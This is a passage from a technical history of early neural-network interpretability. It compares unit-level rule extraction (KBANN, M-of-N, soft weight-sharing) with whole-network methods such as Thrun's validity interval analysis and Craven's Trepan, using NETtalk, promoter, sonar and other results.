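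A unit that takes part in 16 letter-to-sound correspondences doesn't necessarily combine unrelated ones. The vowel unit takes part in many, and the word "vowel" describes them all. Even two distinct regularities in one unit may be related, since one might concern a letter and the other its usual sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not sort the units by whether their regularities were related, so their observation doesn't establish how many units combined unrelated things. It does make short, meaningful rules unlikely for most NETtalk units.

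They simply report the multiple roles, but describe the wider sharing of information as a strength. No single unit or connection was essential, and performance hardly changed when they added a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight, even though the weights averaged only about 0.8 in magnitude. After heavier damage, the network relearned faster than it had originally learned from the same level of accuracy.

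Sejnowski and Rosenberg's 1988 chapter also relates the shared code to human memory. They taught NETtalk random six-letter strings with random pronunciations and varied how many ordinary words came between repetitions. After 64 more words, the network retained the strings better if the repetitions had been spread out. People show the same effect in similar experiments. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reason that a new item has to fit in with everything the network already stores in the same weights, so how information is represented affects how best to teach it. They found the model interesting partly because its code was hard to describe unit by unit.

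### Comparing patterns across networks

Since most individual units had no simple label, Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared patterns of activity over the whole hidden layer. For each of the 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, they averaged each hidden unit's activity over all the cases in which the correspondence occurred. This gave 79 points in a space with one axis for each of the 80 hidden units.

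They then arranged the points in a tree by hierarchical clustering. Each point starts in its own group, and the procedure repeatedly joins the two closest groups until one remains. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. Correspondences with similar patterns join early, and the last join connects the two most distinct groups.

The top split in NETtalk's cluster tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Among the vowels, letter-to-sound correspondences that shared a letter tended to lie together. The consonants were arranged in a more mixed way, based more on similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and no unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another, but the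 trees were the same apart from some details.

Clustering uses only the distances between patterns, which do not change under a rotation like that of the "dog" and "night" units. It can therefore show that two networks hold the same arrangement of sounds along different axes, which a comparison of single units will miss.

The way Sejnowski and Rosenberg coded the task may explain part of the result. The output code gives every simple vowel a height (high, medium or low) but gives simple consonants none, so the hidden layer had to carry this distinction. Correspondences that share a letter also share an input unit, which could make their patterns similar even before training. The researchers compared trained networks with one another but not with an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the tree existed before training.

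The network's behaviour is separate evidence that the main division, between vowels and consonants, matters. Early in training on a child's transcribed speech, it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. Once trained, it rarely confused vowels with consonants, and when it made errors it tended to confuse similar sounds, such as the "th" in "thesis" and the "th" in "these".

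Sejnowski and Rosenberg conclude that researchers should look for a network's stable properties in functional groups of units rather than in single units or connections. This approach recognises a limit of describing units one by one, but it loses some of what a rule provides. The tree shows which letter-to-sound correspondences have similar patterns, but not which letters make the network choose one sound over another. Averaging the patterns also removes the effect of neighbouring letters, which the network needs to pronounce a "c" correctly. Later studies used other statistical tools to look for patterns across whole layers.

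### Prototype signals in a sonar network

Clustering can also help interpret a single unit, as in Gorman and Sejnowski's *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988). Their networks had to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a similarly shaped rock. The data consisted of 208 echoes, each reduced to 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. Gorman and Sejnowski tried hidden layers of up to 24 units.

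The best networks classified about 90 per cent of unfamiliar echoes correctly. A method that gives each echo the class of the most similar known echo classified 82.7 per cent correctly. Three trained people, each tested on 100 echoes, scored between 88 and 97 per cent, though they may have used information in the raw sound that is missing from the 60 numbers.

For each hidden unit, Gorman and Sejnowski multiplied an echo's 60 inputs by the unit's weights and examined the products. Two echoes can give a unit the same net input, and therefore the same activity, one because of energy in the low bands and the other because of energy in the high bands. Their lists of products differ, however. Clustering these lists groups echoes that affect the unit in the same way, and the average of each group serves as a prototype signal.

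In the first photo network, one unit is on for "dog or night". Its weights are both 1, so the products are 1 and 0 for a dog by day, and 0 and 1 for a night photo without a dog. The unit's activity is the same for both photos, but the products differ. A unit with several triggers can therefore be given several prototypes, which don't have to share one name.

Prototypes describe the mixing but do not remove it. A prototype explains how one kind of signal drives one unit, but the reader still has to learn how the other units respond to that signal and how the output combines their responses. The features the networks learned resembled those that human listeners reported using, which makes the descriptions more useful to someone who knows sonar, because the terms are already used in the field. The resemblance is weaker evidence that the networks and the listeners reached their decisions in the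 same way.

### Shared interneurons in the leech

Interneurons in the leech are nerve cells that lie between its sensory cells and the motor neurons that control its muscles. In *Neural Network Analysis of Distributed Representations of Dynamical Sensory-Motor Transformations*, Lockery, Fang and Sejnowski (1989) call these cells "hidden" units by analogy. Each receives several sensory inputs and connects to many motor neurons, and together they coordinate several behaviours.

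Lockery and his co-authors modelled one of these behaviours, the local bending reflex, in which the animal bends away from a touch. They constrained the model to fit the circuit's known anatomy and physiology, and added electrical connections and several response speeds to make the units more like nerve cells. They trained it on input and output patterns measured in experiments, using a form of backpropagation for networks whose activity changes over time.

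The properties of the resulting hidden units matched those of the leech's interneurons. Lockery and colleagues take this as evidence for a distributed rather than a local code in the reflex. The match is a reason not to dismiss shared units as a by-product of training artificial networks. However, it does not imply that a leech learns by backpropagation, and the anatomical constraints had already ruled out many other solutions.

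The study also uses the result to help explain features of the bending circuit that had seemed counterintuitive. An interneuron's connections can look odd to someone who expects the cell to produce one particular movement, but they make more sense if many cells contribute to each movement and none has to produce it alone.

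## Towell and Shavlik: networks built so that each unit has a name

Towell and Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, named their network's units before training it, whereas the researchers who inspected NETtalk and the family-tree network trained first and looked for names afterwards. Their system, KBANN ("knowledge-based artificial neural networks"), turns rules written by experts into a network and corrects the network by backpropagation on examples. It then extracts rules from the trained network. Because the hidden units keep the experts' names, these rules can use the experts' vocabulary.

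### Turning rules into units

Towell and Shavlik explain the translation with four rules:

- A if B and C.
- B if not H.
- B if G and not F.
- C if I and J.

Every term becomes a unit. F, G, H, I and J are inputs, B and C are hidden units, and A is the output. Because two rules can establish B, KBANN adds a hidden unit for each, X and Y, and B is on if either is on. X and Y have no names of their own, but each stands for a rule that a person wrote.

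KBANN gives a large weight to each link that comes from a rule. Craven puts these weights at about 4, or −4 for a "not". KBANN sets the biases so that each unit computes its rule. For example, if unit C has weights of 4 from I and J and a bias of −6, its net input is 2 when both inputs are on and −2 when only one is. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

KBANN also adds links that no rule calls for, with weights near zero, including links from inputs that the experts never mentioned. Training can strengthen these links and weaken the others. In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) explain that training replaces the simple logic of the original rules with less intuitive weighted sums, so even a network that began as a set of rules needs a method to extract rules from it after training.

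This design avoids the problem of unnamed units because people supply the names instead of inferring them from what the network has learned. Training produced a unit for a person's generation in the family-tree network, but a KBANN network would start with such a unit only if an expert had already written a rule about generations. The method therefore suits problems for which somebody has a roughly correct theory, and Towell and Shavlik admit that few real data sets come with one.

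### The assumption that meanings stay put

A name given to a unit before training is useful afterwards only if the unit still does roughly the same job. Towell and Shavlik's extraction method assumes that it does, and that units are nearly on or nearly off. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, their first account of the method, they write that examining trained networks "validates both of these assumptions".

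By 1993 Towell and Shavlik were more careful. They wrote that the units' meanings "usually are quite stable", and cited a 1986 conference paper by Sutton, on problems with backpropagation, as a reason to think that this may not hold in general. They didn't discuss Sutton's argument, explain how they judged whether a unit had kept its meaning, or count the units that had not, so it is hard to know how often units kept their meanings.

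Meanings may be stable in these networks because the weights that define a unit start large and all others start near zero. If the experts' rules are nearly right, small corrections are enough, and the large weights remain the important ones. An ordinary network has no such starting point, and Towell and Shavlik wrote in 1991 that randomly configured networks violate their assumptions.

### Rules for promoters and splice junctions

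Towell and Shavlik extract rules by grouping each unit's incoming weights by size. Their program replaces each weight with its group's average, discards groups that don't affect whether the unit is on, retrains the biases and writes an M-of-N rule where it can. In one of their examples, a unit has three weights of about 6.1 and four of about 1.1, and it is on if the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 10.9. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong inputs reach 12.2, so the weak inputs never matter and the rule is "at least 2 of" the three strong ones. Grouping the weights takes far less computation than testing every combination of inputs.

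Towell and Shavlik tried the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA to which a protein binds to start the expression of a gene. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides (the "letters" A, G, T and C) long. The experts' rules describe two binding sites, "minus 35" and "minus 10", and the twist of the DNA, called "conformation". The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps and the DNA it cuts out when making a protein. For this problem, Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 sequences of 60 nucleotides and 21 textbook rules.

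The experts' rules classified badly on their own. They rejected all 53 promoters, so they classified half the sequences correctly, and they got 61 per cent of the splice-junction examples right. Towell and Shavlik compared M-of-N extraction with SUBSET, their version of the older search for combinations of inputs that turn a unit on, and with three programs that learn or revise rules without a network. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, using each part as the test set in turn, and repeated the procedure ten times.

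On the promoter problem, the M-of-N rules made significantly fewer errors on unseen sequences than the rules from any other method, and about as few as the networks. On splice junctions they again matched the networks, but so did two programs that learned rules directly from the data. The SUBSET rules were much worse than the networks on both problems.

SUBSET also produced far more rules, with 322 rules and 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules and 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N method described a promoter network in nine rules. Several of these are weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links. Both methods were applied to the same networks with the same unit names, so the M-of-N rule set was shorter because of its more compact rule language, not because the units had names.

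Saito and Nakano's 1988 program, which tests rules on the whole network, produced even longer lists of rules. Towell and Shavlik report that it extracted more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs, even though each rule was limited to four conditions. They suggest that Saito and Nakano went straight from inputs to outputs because they had no expert rules for naming the hidden units, and warn that such a method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules". These counts are only loosely comparable with Towell and Shavlik's own, since the tasks were different and a rule that skips the hidden units has to spell out everything that a named intermediate term would abbreviate.

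The M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network for 93 per cent of the splice-junction training examples and 99 per cent of the promoter ones. But for the examples that the network got wrong, agreement fell to 31 per cent for splice junctions and 10 per cent for promoters. Towell and Shavlik suspect that extraction removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. This produces better rules about DNA, but the rules usually cannot explain why the network made a particular mistake, because they do not make it themselves.

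The promoter rules also give some idea of how much a unit's meaning could change. One expert rule recognises the minus-10 site by T, A and T at positions −12, −11 and −7. The most similar extracted rule requires at least two of C, A and T at those positions. It also forbids A or G at the first, anything but A at the second, and C or G at the third. This leaves three accepted combinations, the original T-A-T and the new C-A-T and C-A-A. The name "minus 10" still fits because it refers to a place on the DNA, and a unit can keep that kind of name even if the sequences it responds to there change a good deal.

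After training, the network also stopped using "conformation". One of the programs without a network dropped the same rules. Towell and Shavlik take this as evidence that nucleotides outside the two binding sites matter less than the biological theory had suggested, a conclusion they could draw only because the unused part of the network had a name.

### When the experts' rules lack a concept

Towell and Shavlik end their 1993 article with a list of limitations. The first is that a network must be comprehensible before training. Another is that it can stop being comprehensible if it lacks a term it needs to express a concept. They write that such a network "will modify existing terms to cover the vocabulary shortfall", which often leads to large shifts in meaning.

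For example, suppose that in the small network above, A should be on if B is on together with either C or another input, K, which no rule mentions. Suppose also that K has no direct link to A. Training can then raise the weight from K to C until it reaches 8. With weights of 4 from I and J and a bias of −6, as before, unit C is now on if I and J are both on, or if K is on. This rule describes the unit exactly, but the label "C" is wrong whenever K alone turns the unit on. If K is unrelated to I and J, the unit has become mixed.

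This is close to the later theory of limited capacity, in which units mix concepts because a layer has more features to store than it has units. Towell and Shavlik also describe a network that needs more concepts than it has places for, and say that existing units take on the extra ones. Their remedy, adding hidden units, is also what one would expect from a capacity theory.

But "modify" covers several different changes. The weights from I and J might shrink while the weight from K grows, until C responds to K alone. The unit would then have the wrong name but still only one meaning, so relabeling it would fix the problem. Relabeling wouldn't help if C came to respond to "I and J, or K", because the unit would then have more than one meaning. Towell and Shavlik are concerned that the rules become hard to understand, which either change could cause, and they don't distinguish between the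 two.

They also describe a shortage of terms, which need not be a shortage of units. The promoter network had learned to disregard "conformation", so the units for those rules contributed little. If it had needed another concept, it could have used those units without changing the meaning of a useful term. In the theory of limited capacity, by contrast, the network has too few units to give each feature its own. A shortage of terms also can't explain mixing in an ordinary network, which starts with none. NETtalk had about one hidden unit for every letter-to-sound correspondence in its training words, and most of its units still had more than one role.

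Towell and Shavlik also don't explain which unit will absorb a missing concept, or when two concepts can share a unit with little harm because they rarely occur together. They do offer a cause of shifting meanings and a testable prediction, that adding a unit for the missing concept should let the old unit keep its original meaning. They don't report testing this, and they give no example of a unit whose meaning had shifted.

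Modifying existing terms can also fail altogether. In further tests on artificial problems, Towell and Shavlik spoiled the correct rules before building the network. In one problem, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. The network failed to learn even its training examples for seven of the 15 spoiled versions, although a network with random starting weights could learn the problem reliably from 47 per cent of all possible examples. They had hoped that a network with bad rules would learn as if it had none, but it got stuck. In a simpler problem, where the network could learn the concept, the M-of-N method recovered the original rules in four trials out of five.

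### Spare units without names

The splice-junction rules had a gap of the kind that Towell and Shavlik describe. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, report that the rules lack some of the intermediate terms the task requires, and that the network needs extra hidden units to reach high accuracy. They added what they call cone units, each of which covers 20 consecutive nucleotides and overlaps the next by half. The weights of these units start at random values near zero, because nobody knows in advance what the units should detect.

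The cone units improved the accuracy of both the networks and the extracted rules, but they brought back the problem that KBANN had avoided, because Towell and colleagues could label a cone only by its position. For example, "E/I[−20..−1]" is a cone that covers the 20 nucleotides before a junction and feeds the output for exon/intron boundaries, one of the two types of splice junction. This label shows the reader where to look but doesn't name a concept. The cones were also less reliably on or off than the units built from rules, so the researchers sometimes had to steepen the cones' logistic curves during training.

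They connected each cone to a single output, because two outputs sharing a cone could use it to encode different features. This suggests that they saw the danger of mixing. The restriction removes one way for a unit to become mixed, though a cone can still combine two unrelated features that count towards the same output. It might have reduced accuracy if sharing hidden units were important for classification, but they cite a 1990 study by Dietterich and others that suggests it is not.

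The rules for the cones were short, with at most six conditions each. About two thirds of the conditions in a typical set recurred in at least six of the nine other training runs, which is good evidence that the cones had picked up something real. One short pattern is clearly spread across two labels, since the rules for two overlapping exon/intron cones both test for C, A and G in the last three positions before the junction. Towell and colleagues write that the rules seem to identify biologically significant structures, but they were still working on a detailed assessment at the time.

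Later work on KBANN continued to add units. According to *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, a KBANN network with two rules for a term cannot learn a third unless its layout changes, and the programs TopGen and REGENT search for better layouts. Mooney and Shavlik also recommend adding some spare hidden units in case the experts have missed a rule. The problem of naming a unit returns whenever its meaning has to come from training.

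### Clustered weights in ordinary networks

The M-of-N method depends on a unit's weights falling into a few groups of similar values. KBANN networks tend to have such groups because their weights start out grouped. Ordinary networks do not, and Towell found in his 1991 thesis that the method failed to extract small, accurate rule sets from them. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to produce the groups during training. Craven gives a fuller account in his thesis.

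He used soft weight-sharing, a training method that Nowlan and Hinton had developed to improve accuracy on new examples. It adds a term to the usual prediction error E:

cost = λE − Σᵢ log( Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ) )

Each pⱼ is a bell curve over the possible values of a weight, πⱼ is the share of weights that the curve accounts for, and λ balances accuracy against simplicity. A weight near the centre of a curve has a high density there, which lowers the cost. Training therefore pulls each weight towards the centres of the curves with a strength of

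Σⱼ rⱼ (μⱼ − wᵢ) / σⱼ²

where μⱼ is the centre of a curve, σⱼ its width, and rⱼ the probability that the weight belongs to it. If a curve centred on 4 with a width of 0.5 accounts fully for two weights of 3.5 and 4.5, it pulls the first up and the second down with a strength of 2 each. The curves move and change width during training as well. In the original version all the weights in a network share one set of curves. Craven gave each hidden and output unit five curves of its own, since M-of-N extraction groups weights one unit at a time.

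He tested the method on the promoters and on a five-class problem from the NETtalk data. Each network had either no hidden units or a single layer of 5, 10, 15 or 20, whichever did best in preliminary tests. He compared the method with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the data and converts them into rules.

| | NETtalk: accuracy | Rules | Conditions | Promoters: accuracy | Rules | Conditions |
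|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 87.0% | – | – | 92.1% | – | – |
| M-of-N rules, soft weight-sharing | 83.0% | 17.5 | 661.9 | 88.9% | 8.2 | 119.6 |
| C4.5 rules | 79.9% | 233.5 | 466.5 | 86.5% | 23.2 | 47.3 |

The extracted rules were significantly more accurate than C4.5's on both problems, though on NETtalk they were four percentage points less accurate than the networks. Craven and Shavlik call their rules "reasonably comprehensible". That description fits the number of rules better than their length, since an average NETtalk rule had about 38 conditions, compared with two for C4.5.

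Craven also extracted rules from networks trained without soft weight-sharing. On promoters, to his surprise, leaving it out made essentially no difference. On NETtalk, accuracy without it stayed the same (83.1 per cent) and the number of rules was slightly lower at 16.0, but the rules contained 724.5 conditions in total. With soft weight-sharing the total was 616.1, about 108 conditions or 15 per cent fewer. (Craven gives 616.1 for this comparison but 661.9 in his main results.) The extraction method thus also worked on ordinarily trained networks, and soft weight-sharing mainly shortened some long rules.

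Clustering could not have given the units names. The penalty added by soft weight-sharing depends on the values of the weights, regardless of which inputs they come from. If one weight of 3.9 comes from an input about vowels and another of 4.1 comes from an unrelated input, the penalty moves both towards 4. The rule is then shorter because it treats the two inputs as interchangeable, even though their meanings are still unrelated.

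The two weights of the "dog or night" unit in the photo network are equal. They already form a perfect cluster, so further clustering could not make the unit's rule more meaningful.

Towell and Shavlik had hoped that training methods of this kind would make M-of-N extraction work on networks that are not built from rules. By their measures, accuracy and the number of rules and conditions, Craven largely succeeded. But he concedes that the method still "implicitly assumes that individual units correspond to meaningful concepts", and by the time he wrote the thesis he preferred his newer algorithm, Trepan, which needs no rules for hidden units.

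## Thrun and Craven: describing the whole network instead of its units

In the mid-1990s Thrun and Craven each explained why rules for single hidden units tend to fail, and both described the network as a whole instead. Thrun, at the University of Bonn, presented a method in 1994 that proves rules about a network's inputs and outputs. Craven, a student of Shavlik's at Wisconsin, wrote a program that queries a network and summarises its outputs in a decision tree.

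### Thrun's case against one rule per unit

Thrun observes that most extraction methods of the time worked unit by unit. This is easiest when units have few connections and are either on or off, so some researchers used special training, starting weights or layouts to obtain such networks. He writes that in a distributed code, individual hidden units "typically do not represent clear, logical entities", so it is unclear what a rule for such a unit describes.

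One reply is to build networks with extraction in mind, as Towell and Shavlik did. Thrun objects that this would exclude most existing networks, whose designers had barely considered extraction. He also objects that it would discourage distributed, graded codes, which researchers often credited with a network's ability to generalize.

The second objection relies on the kind of argument that Hinton and colleagues made with chimpanzees and onions, and Thrun doesn't test it by comparing a distributed network with a readable one. Training a network to suit extraction doesn't always reduce its accuracy, since the networks Craven trained with soft weight-sharing were about as accurate as his ordinary ones. But soft weight-sharing only groups the weights and still allows a distributed code, so this result doesn't show whether the objection is right.

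Craven's own objection is that a network with a special layout or training method tends to learn different things from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network predicts best on some problem, rules extracted from the special network don't explain the best predictor. In his words, researchers who extract rules from special networks have "dodged the issue". His objection doesn't depend on distributed codes being useful.

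### Proving a rule without naming the hidden units

Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, gives each unit a range of permitted activities. To test a rule such as "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the answer is yes", the program restricts the inputs to those ranges and the answer to no. It then narrows the units' ranges, since the ranges in each layer limit the possible activities in the layers before and after it. The program finds each new limit by linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If the constraints contradict one another, no input can make the rule false, so the rule is proved.

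A small example shows why it helps to work in both directions. Let p and q take any value from 0 to 1, and let two logistic hidden units have the net inputs

h1: 10p − 10q − 5

h2: 10p + 10q − 15

The network outputs "yes" when h1 + h2 is above 0.5, and the rule to test is "if p = 1, then yes". Working forwards, the program finds that each hidden unit can have any activity from 0.007 to 0.993. Their sum could then be far below 0.5, so the rule remains unproved. An earlier method by Gallant would stop there. Working backwards, the program starts from the fact that a "no" requires both units to be below 0.5. With p at 1, h1 is below 0.5 only if q is above 0.5, and h2 is below 0.5 only if q is below 0.5. No value of q does both, so the rule is true. One could describe h1 as "p without q" and h2 as "p with q", but the proof doesn't use these descriptions.

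To find rules worth testing, Thrun starts from a single case, for which the rule "exactly these inputs give this answer" is trivially true. The program then widens the permitted range of each input in small steps and checks after each step that the rule still holds.

### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned from 8,192 examples how a robot arm's joint angles determine the position of its tip. The rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the tip into the table the arm stood on. The network had four inputs, five hidden units and four outputs. Thrun writes that the real-valued and distributed code would make it difficult to extract rules unit by unit, but he doesn't describe the hidden units or report trying it.

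Some of the rules are short and clear. For example, the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and the third is at most 27.3 degrees. The program started with an upper and a lower limit for each of the five joints, and was able to drop eight of those ten limits. This rule covers 17.1 per cent of all joint settings, and an engineer could check it against the arm.

The complete set of rules is another matter.

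| Number of rules | Average share of settings covered by one rule | Share covered by all the rules together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough, on average, to cover more than half of the settings, but in his table 100 rules still cover less than half. The table is the safer guide because it gives coverage at four sizes of rule set.

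The rules also overlap heavily. Each of the ten thousand rules covers 0.335 per cent of the space, which adds up to 33.5 times the whole space, yet together they cover only 84.4 per cent of it. A covered setting therefore falls under about 40 rules on average.

Distributed hidden units can't explain this length, since the rules don't mention hidden units. Thrun attributes it to the curved boundary between safe and unsafe settings. Each rule describes a box with flat sides, so the boxes near the boundary become smaller and smaller, and no finite number of them fills the space. The rule language also accounts for the 35 rules that described a majority vote. A global method can therefore produce far too many rules even though it avoids meaningless terms.

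Thrun's rules are all exactly true of the network, which most methods could not guarantee, but they do not cover the remaining 15.6 per cent of settings. The method can also miss true rules because it analyses one layer of weights at a time. Thrun had more success on the MONK's problems, a set of artificial benchmark tasks, where he reports that the method recovered compact versions of the concepts the networks had been taught.

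Thrun ends by calling it "generally questionable" whether anyone will ever find a technique that turns arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact, and he adds that "neural networks are their own best description". A network is a complete description of what it computes, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the arm is safe in one position and not in another. For some networks, then, one has to give up either accuracy or brevity, and Craven decided to give up some of the accuracy that Thrun had kept.

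### What Craven wrote about hidden units

Craven gives three reasons why trained networks are hard to understand. They have hundreds or thousands of weights, the effect of one input can depend on the values of others, and the hidden units that combine the inputs often learn distributed representations. He explains that in these representations, patterns of activity across many hidden units often encode the features that mean something to an expert, and "each hidden unit may play a part in representing numerous derived features".

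The remark about patterns describes spreading, and the one about single units describes mixing. Together they give a fuller account than Thrun, who says only that the units fail to represent clear entities. They also imply that finding all the units involved in a concept would not be enough, because each unit's rule could still cover unrelated cases.

Craven makes little use of the point about mixing, that one unit may serve several features. He lists spreading among his objections to local methods but doesn't return to mixing there, although it is the more serious problem for a method that has to name each unit.

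He also gives no example of a mixed unit or estimate of how common such units are. His evidence is a reference to Hinton's 1986 work, and by writing "may", he leaves open whether a typical unit has several roles. He does not consider whether the features that share a unit are related, so "numerous derived features" could describe either a confusing unit or a harmless one, like the unit for "green" in the colour-and-shape code.

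Craven explains what an understandable description would look like by quoting a 1983 principle from the machine-learning researcher Michalski: the components of a learned description should be comprehensible as single "chunks" of information that can be put directly into natural language. Even a short rule does not meet this standard if its conditions are unnamed hidden units.

### Trepan: questioning the network

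Craven's program, Trepan, describes a network with a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next test, until a branch ends in an answer. Trepan's tests refer only to the network's inputs. The program needs no access to the hidden units because it only presents cases to the network and records the answers.

When a program learns a decision tree directly from data, each test divides the examples into smaller groups, so the tests far down a branch rest on very few of them. Trepan can avoid this by making up new cases that satisfy all the tests so far and having the network classify them. In most of Craven's experiments, it used at least 10,000 cases to choose each test or answer. It draws the new cases from a simple model of the training data, which records how often each input takes each value but largely ignores how the inputs depend on one another.

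Trepan starts with a tree that gives the same answer for everything. It then extends the tree at the point where this could improve fidelity the most, which it estimates as

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Here "reach" is the share of cases that arrive at a given point in the tree, and "fidelity" is how often the tree's current answer there matches the network's. A point that 40 per cent of cases reach, with 90 per cent fidelity, has a priority of 0.04. One that 10 per cent of cases reach, with 70 per cent fidelity, has a priority of 0.03, so it comes later even though the tree disagrees with the network more often there.

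A branch ends when the network has given the same answer for enough cases in a row. If Trepan is to tolerate a share ε of exceptions, the number of unanimous answers it needs is

n = z²(1 − ε) / ε

where z depends on how certain it has to be. For a tolerance of 5 per cent and a certainty of 95 per cent, z is 1.645 and n is 52. The user can also limit the size of the tree. Craven allowed up to 31 tests and kept the version that agreed best with the network on cases he had set aside.

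Trepan's tests have the same M-of-N form as Towell and Shavlik's rules. When Craven restricted the program to single-input tests, the trees usually needed more tests to reach the same fidelity. On the promoter task, a tree with one M-of-N test agreed with the network more often than much larger trees of single-input tests did.

### How closely the trees follow the networks

Craven tested Trepan on six classification problems and compared its trees with those of C4.5, which learns from the training data alone.

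| Problem | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: Trepan | Accuracy: C4.5 | Trepan's fidelity | Tests in Trepan's tree | Conditions in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| NETtalk (stress only) | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 |
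| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 |

Craven gives the fidelity for the votes as 97.7 per cent in his summary but 96.8 per cent in his table of results. He chose problems on which networks predict better than ordinary decision trees, since otherwise there would be little reason to extract anything from a network. The comparison with C4.5 therefore applies only to problems of this kind.

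A tree and a network that are both usually right will agree most of the time even if they work quite differently. A stricter test is whether the tree also reproduces the network's mistakes. Craven doesn't report this, but for problems with two classes one can calculate it from his figures. The tree and the network disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so the share of cases that both get wrong is

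(network's errors + tree's errors − disagreements) / 2

For heart disease, the tree and the network are both wrong in (15.5 + 16.8 − 4.0) / 2, or about 14 per cent of cases, so the tree repeats about nine out of ten of the network's mistakes. It repeats 85 per cent of them for the votes, but only 59 per cent for promoters and 58 per cent for protein-coding DNA. Towell and Shavlik's rules agreed with their promoter networks on only 10 per cent of the examples that the networks got wrong. They used a smaller data set and measured this on training examples, so the two promoter figures are only roughly comparable. Trepan's trees nevertheless look more like descriptions of the network than those rules do, though on the DNA problems they don't repeat about two in five of its mistakes.

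Craven's work on the telephone problem is the best example of what a global method can do. He applied Trepan to groups of twenty networks that voted on each answer. Each group had 942 units and nearly 11,000 weights and biases on average, and a tree of nine or ten tests matched the group's answers in 89.3 per cent of cases.

On the same problem, fidelity rose to more than 95 per cent when Craven stopped Trepan from inventing cases and let it use only the training examples. He suggests that the inputs in this problem depend on one another in ways that Trepan's model of the data overlooks, so many of the invented cases were misleading. But the invented cases clearly helped on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. Drawing them evenly from all possible inputs, without any model of the data, gave worse results on heart disease, NETtalk and especially telephone faults.

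A description of the whole network therefore depends on which cases the program tests. Thrun measured the share of all possible joint settings that his rules covered, but that share may be different for the settings a working robot uses. Craven concentrated on cases that were likely to occur in practice, so his trees may be wrong about unusual ones.

### Networks that nobody had built for extraction

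Craven also applied Trepan to two networks that other researchers had trained without rule extraction in mind. This is relevant to Thrun's complaint that unit-by-unit methods exclude most existing networks.

Weigend and colleagues had trained a network with 15 hidden units to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Trepan produced a tree of five tests to describe when the network predicted a rise and when it predicted a fall. On the 216 test days, the network was right 61.6 per cent of the time, Trepan's tree 60.6 per cent, and a tree of 103 tests produced by C4.5 52.8 per cent. With so few days, none of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

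The tree agreed with the network only about 80 per cent of the time, but an investor following either one would have had very similar gains and losses. Craven explains that many of the network's predictions are close to zero, so a tiny difference can change a predicted rise into a predicted fall. This lowers the fidelity score but hardly affects the investment.

Craven could check a similar explanation on a network that Crites and Barto had trained to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network estimates the values of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, and takes the better option. A tree with four tests chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 per cent of situations, depending on the pattern of traffic. Craven plotted the network's estimates and found that the tree disagreed mainly where the two values were nearly equal, and almost always agreed where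 one was clearly higher. He suggests adding a third answer, "either", for the close cases.

### The local and the global method on the same networks

Craven ran his local M-of-N method and Trepan on the same NETtalk and promoter networks, which allows a direct comparison.

| | NETtalk: accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions | Promoters: accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-of-N rules for each unit | 83.0% | 91.5% | 661.9 | 88.9% | 89.3% | 119.6 |
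| Trepan's trees | 84.8% | 92.1% | 71.7 | 89.1% | 91.7% | 119.7 |

Trepan has higher fidelity than the unit-by-unit rules, but only by 0.6 points on NETtalk and 2.4 points on promoters. Its trees are much shorter on NETtalk, with about a ninth as many conditions. On promoters, the two descriptions are equally long, and Craven thinks decision trees suit this problem badly because the networks give weight to many of the 57 inputs.

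These results favour a global method because its descriptions were shorter on one problem and, more weakly, because they had higher fidelity on both. Craven didn't measure how distributed the hidden layers were, so the results don't directly test what he wrote about distributed codes. The unit-by-unit rules were still useful predictors, with a fidelity of 91.5 per cent.

Counting conditions also ignores what should be the trees' main advantage, which is that their conditions refer to named inputs that mean something to an expert. A condition on an unnamed hidden unit counts the same. Craven uses length as a proxy for comprehensibility and cites psychological studies in which people preferred simple concepts, but he doesn't report asking experts to read either kind of description. His measurements therefore can't show whether the trees fix the problem he finds in local methods.

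### Tests that need names of their own

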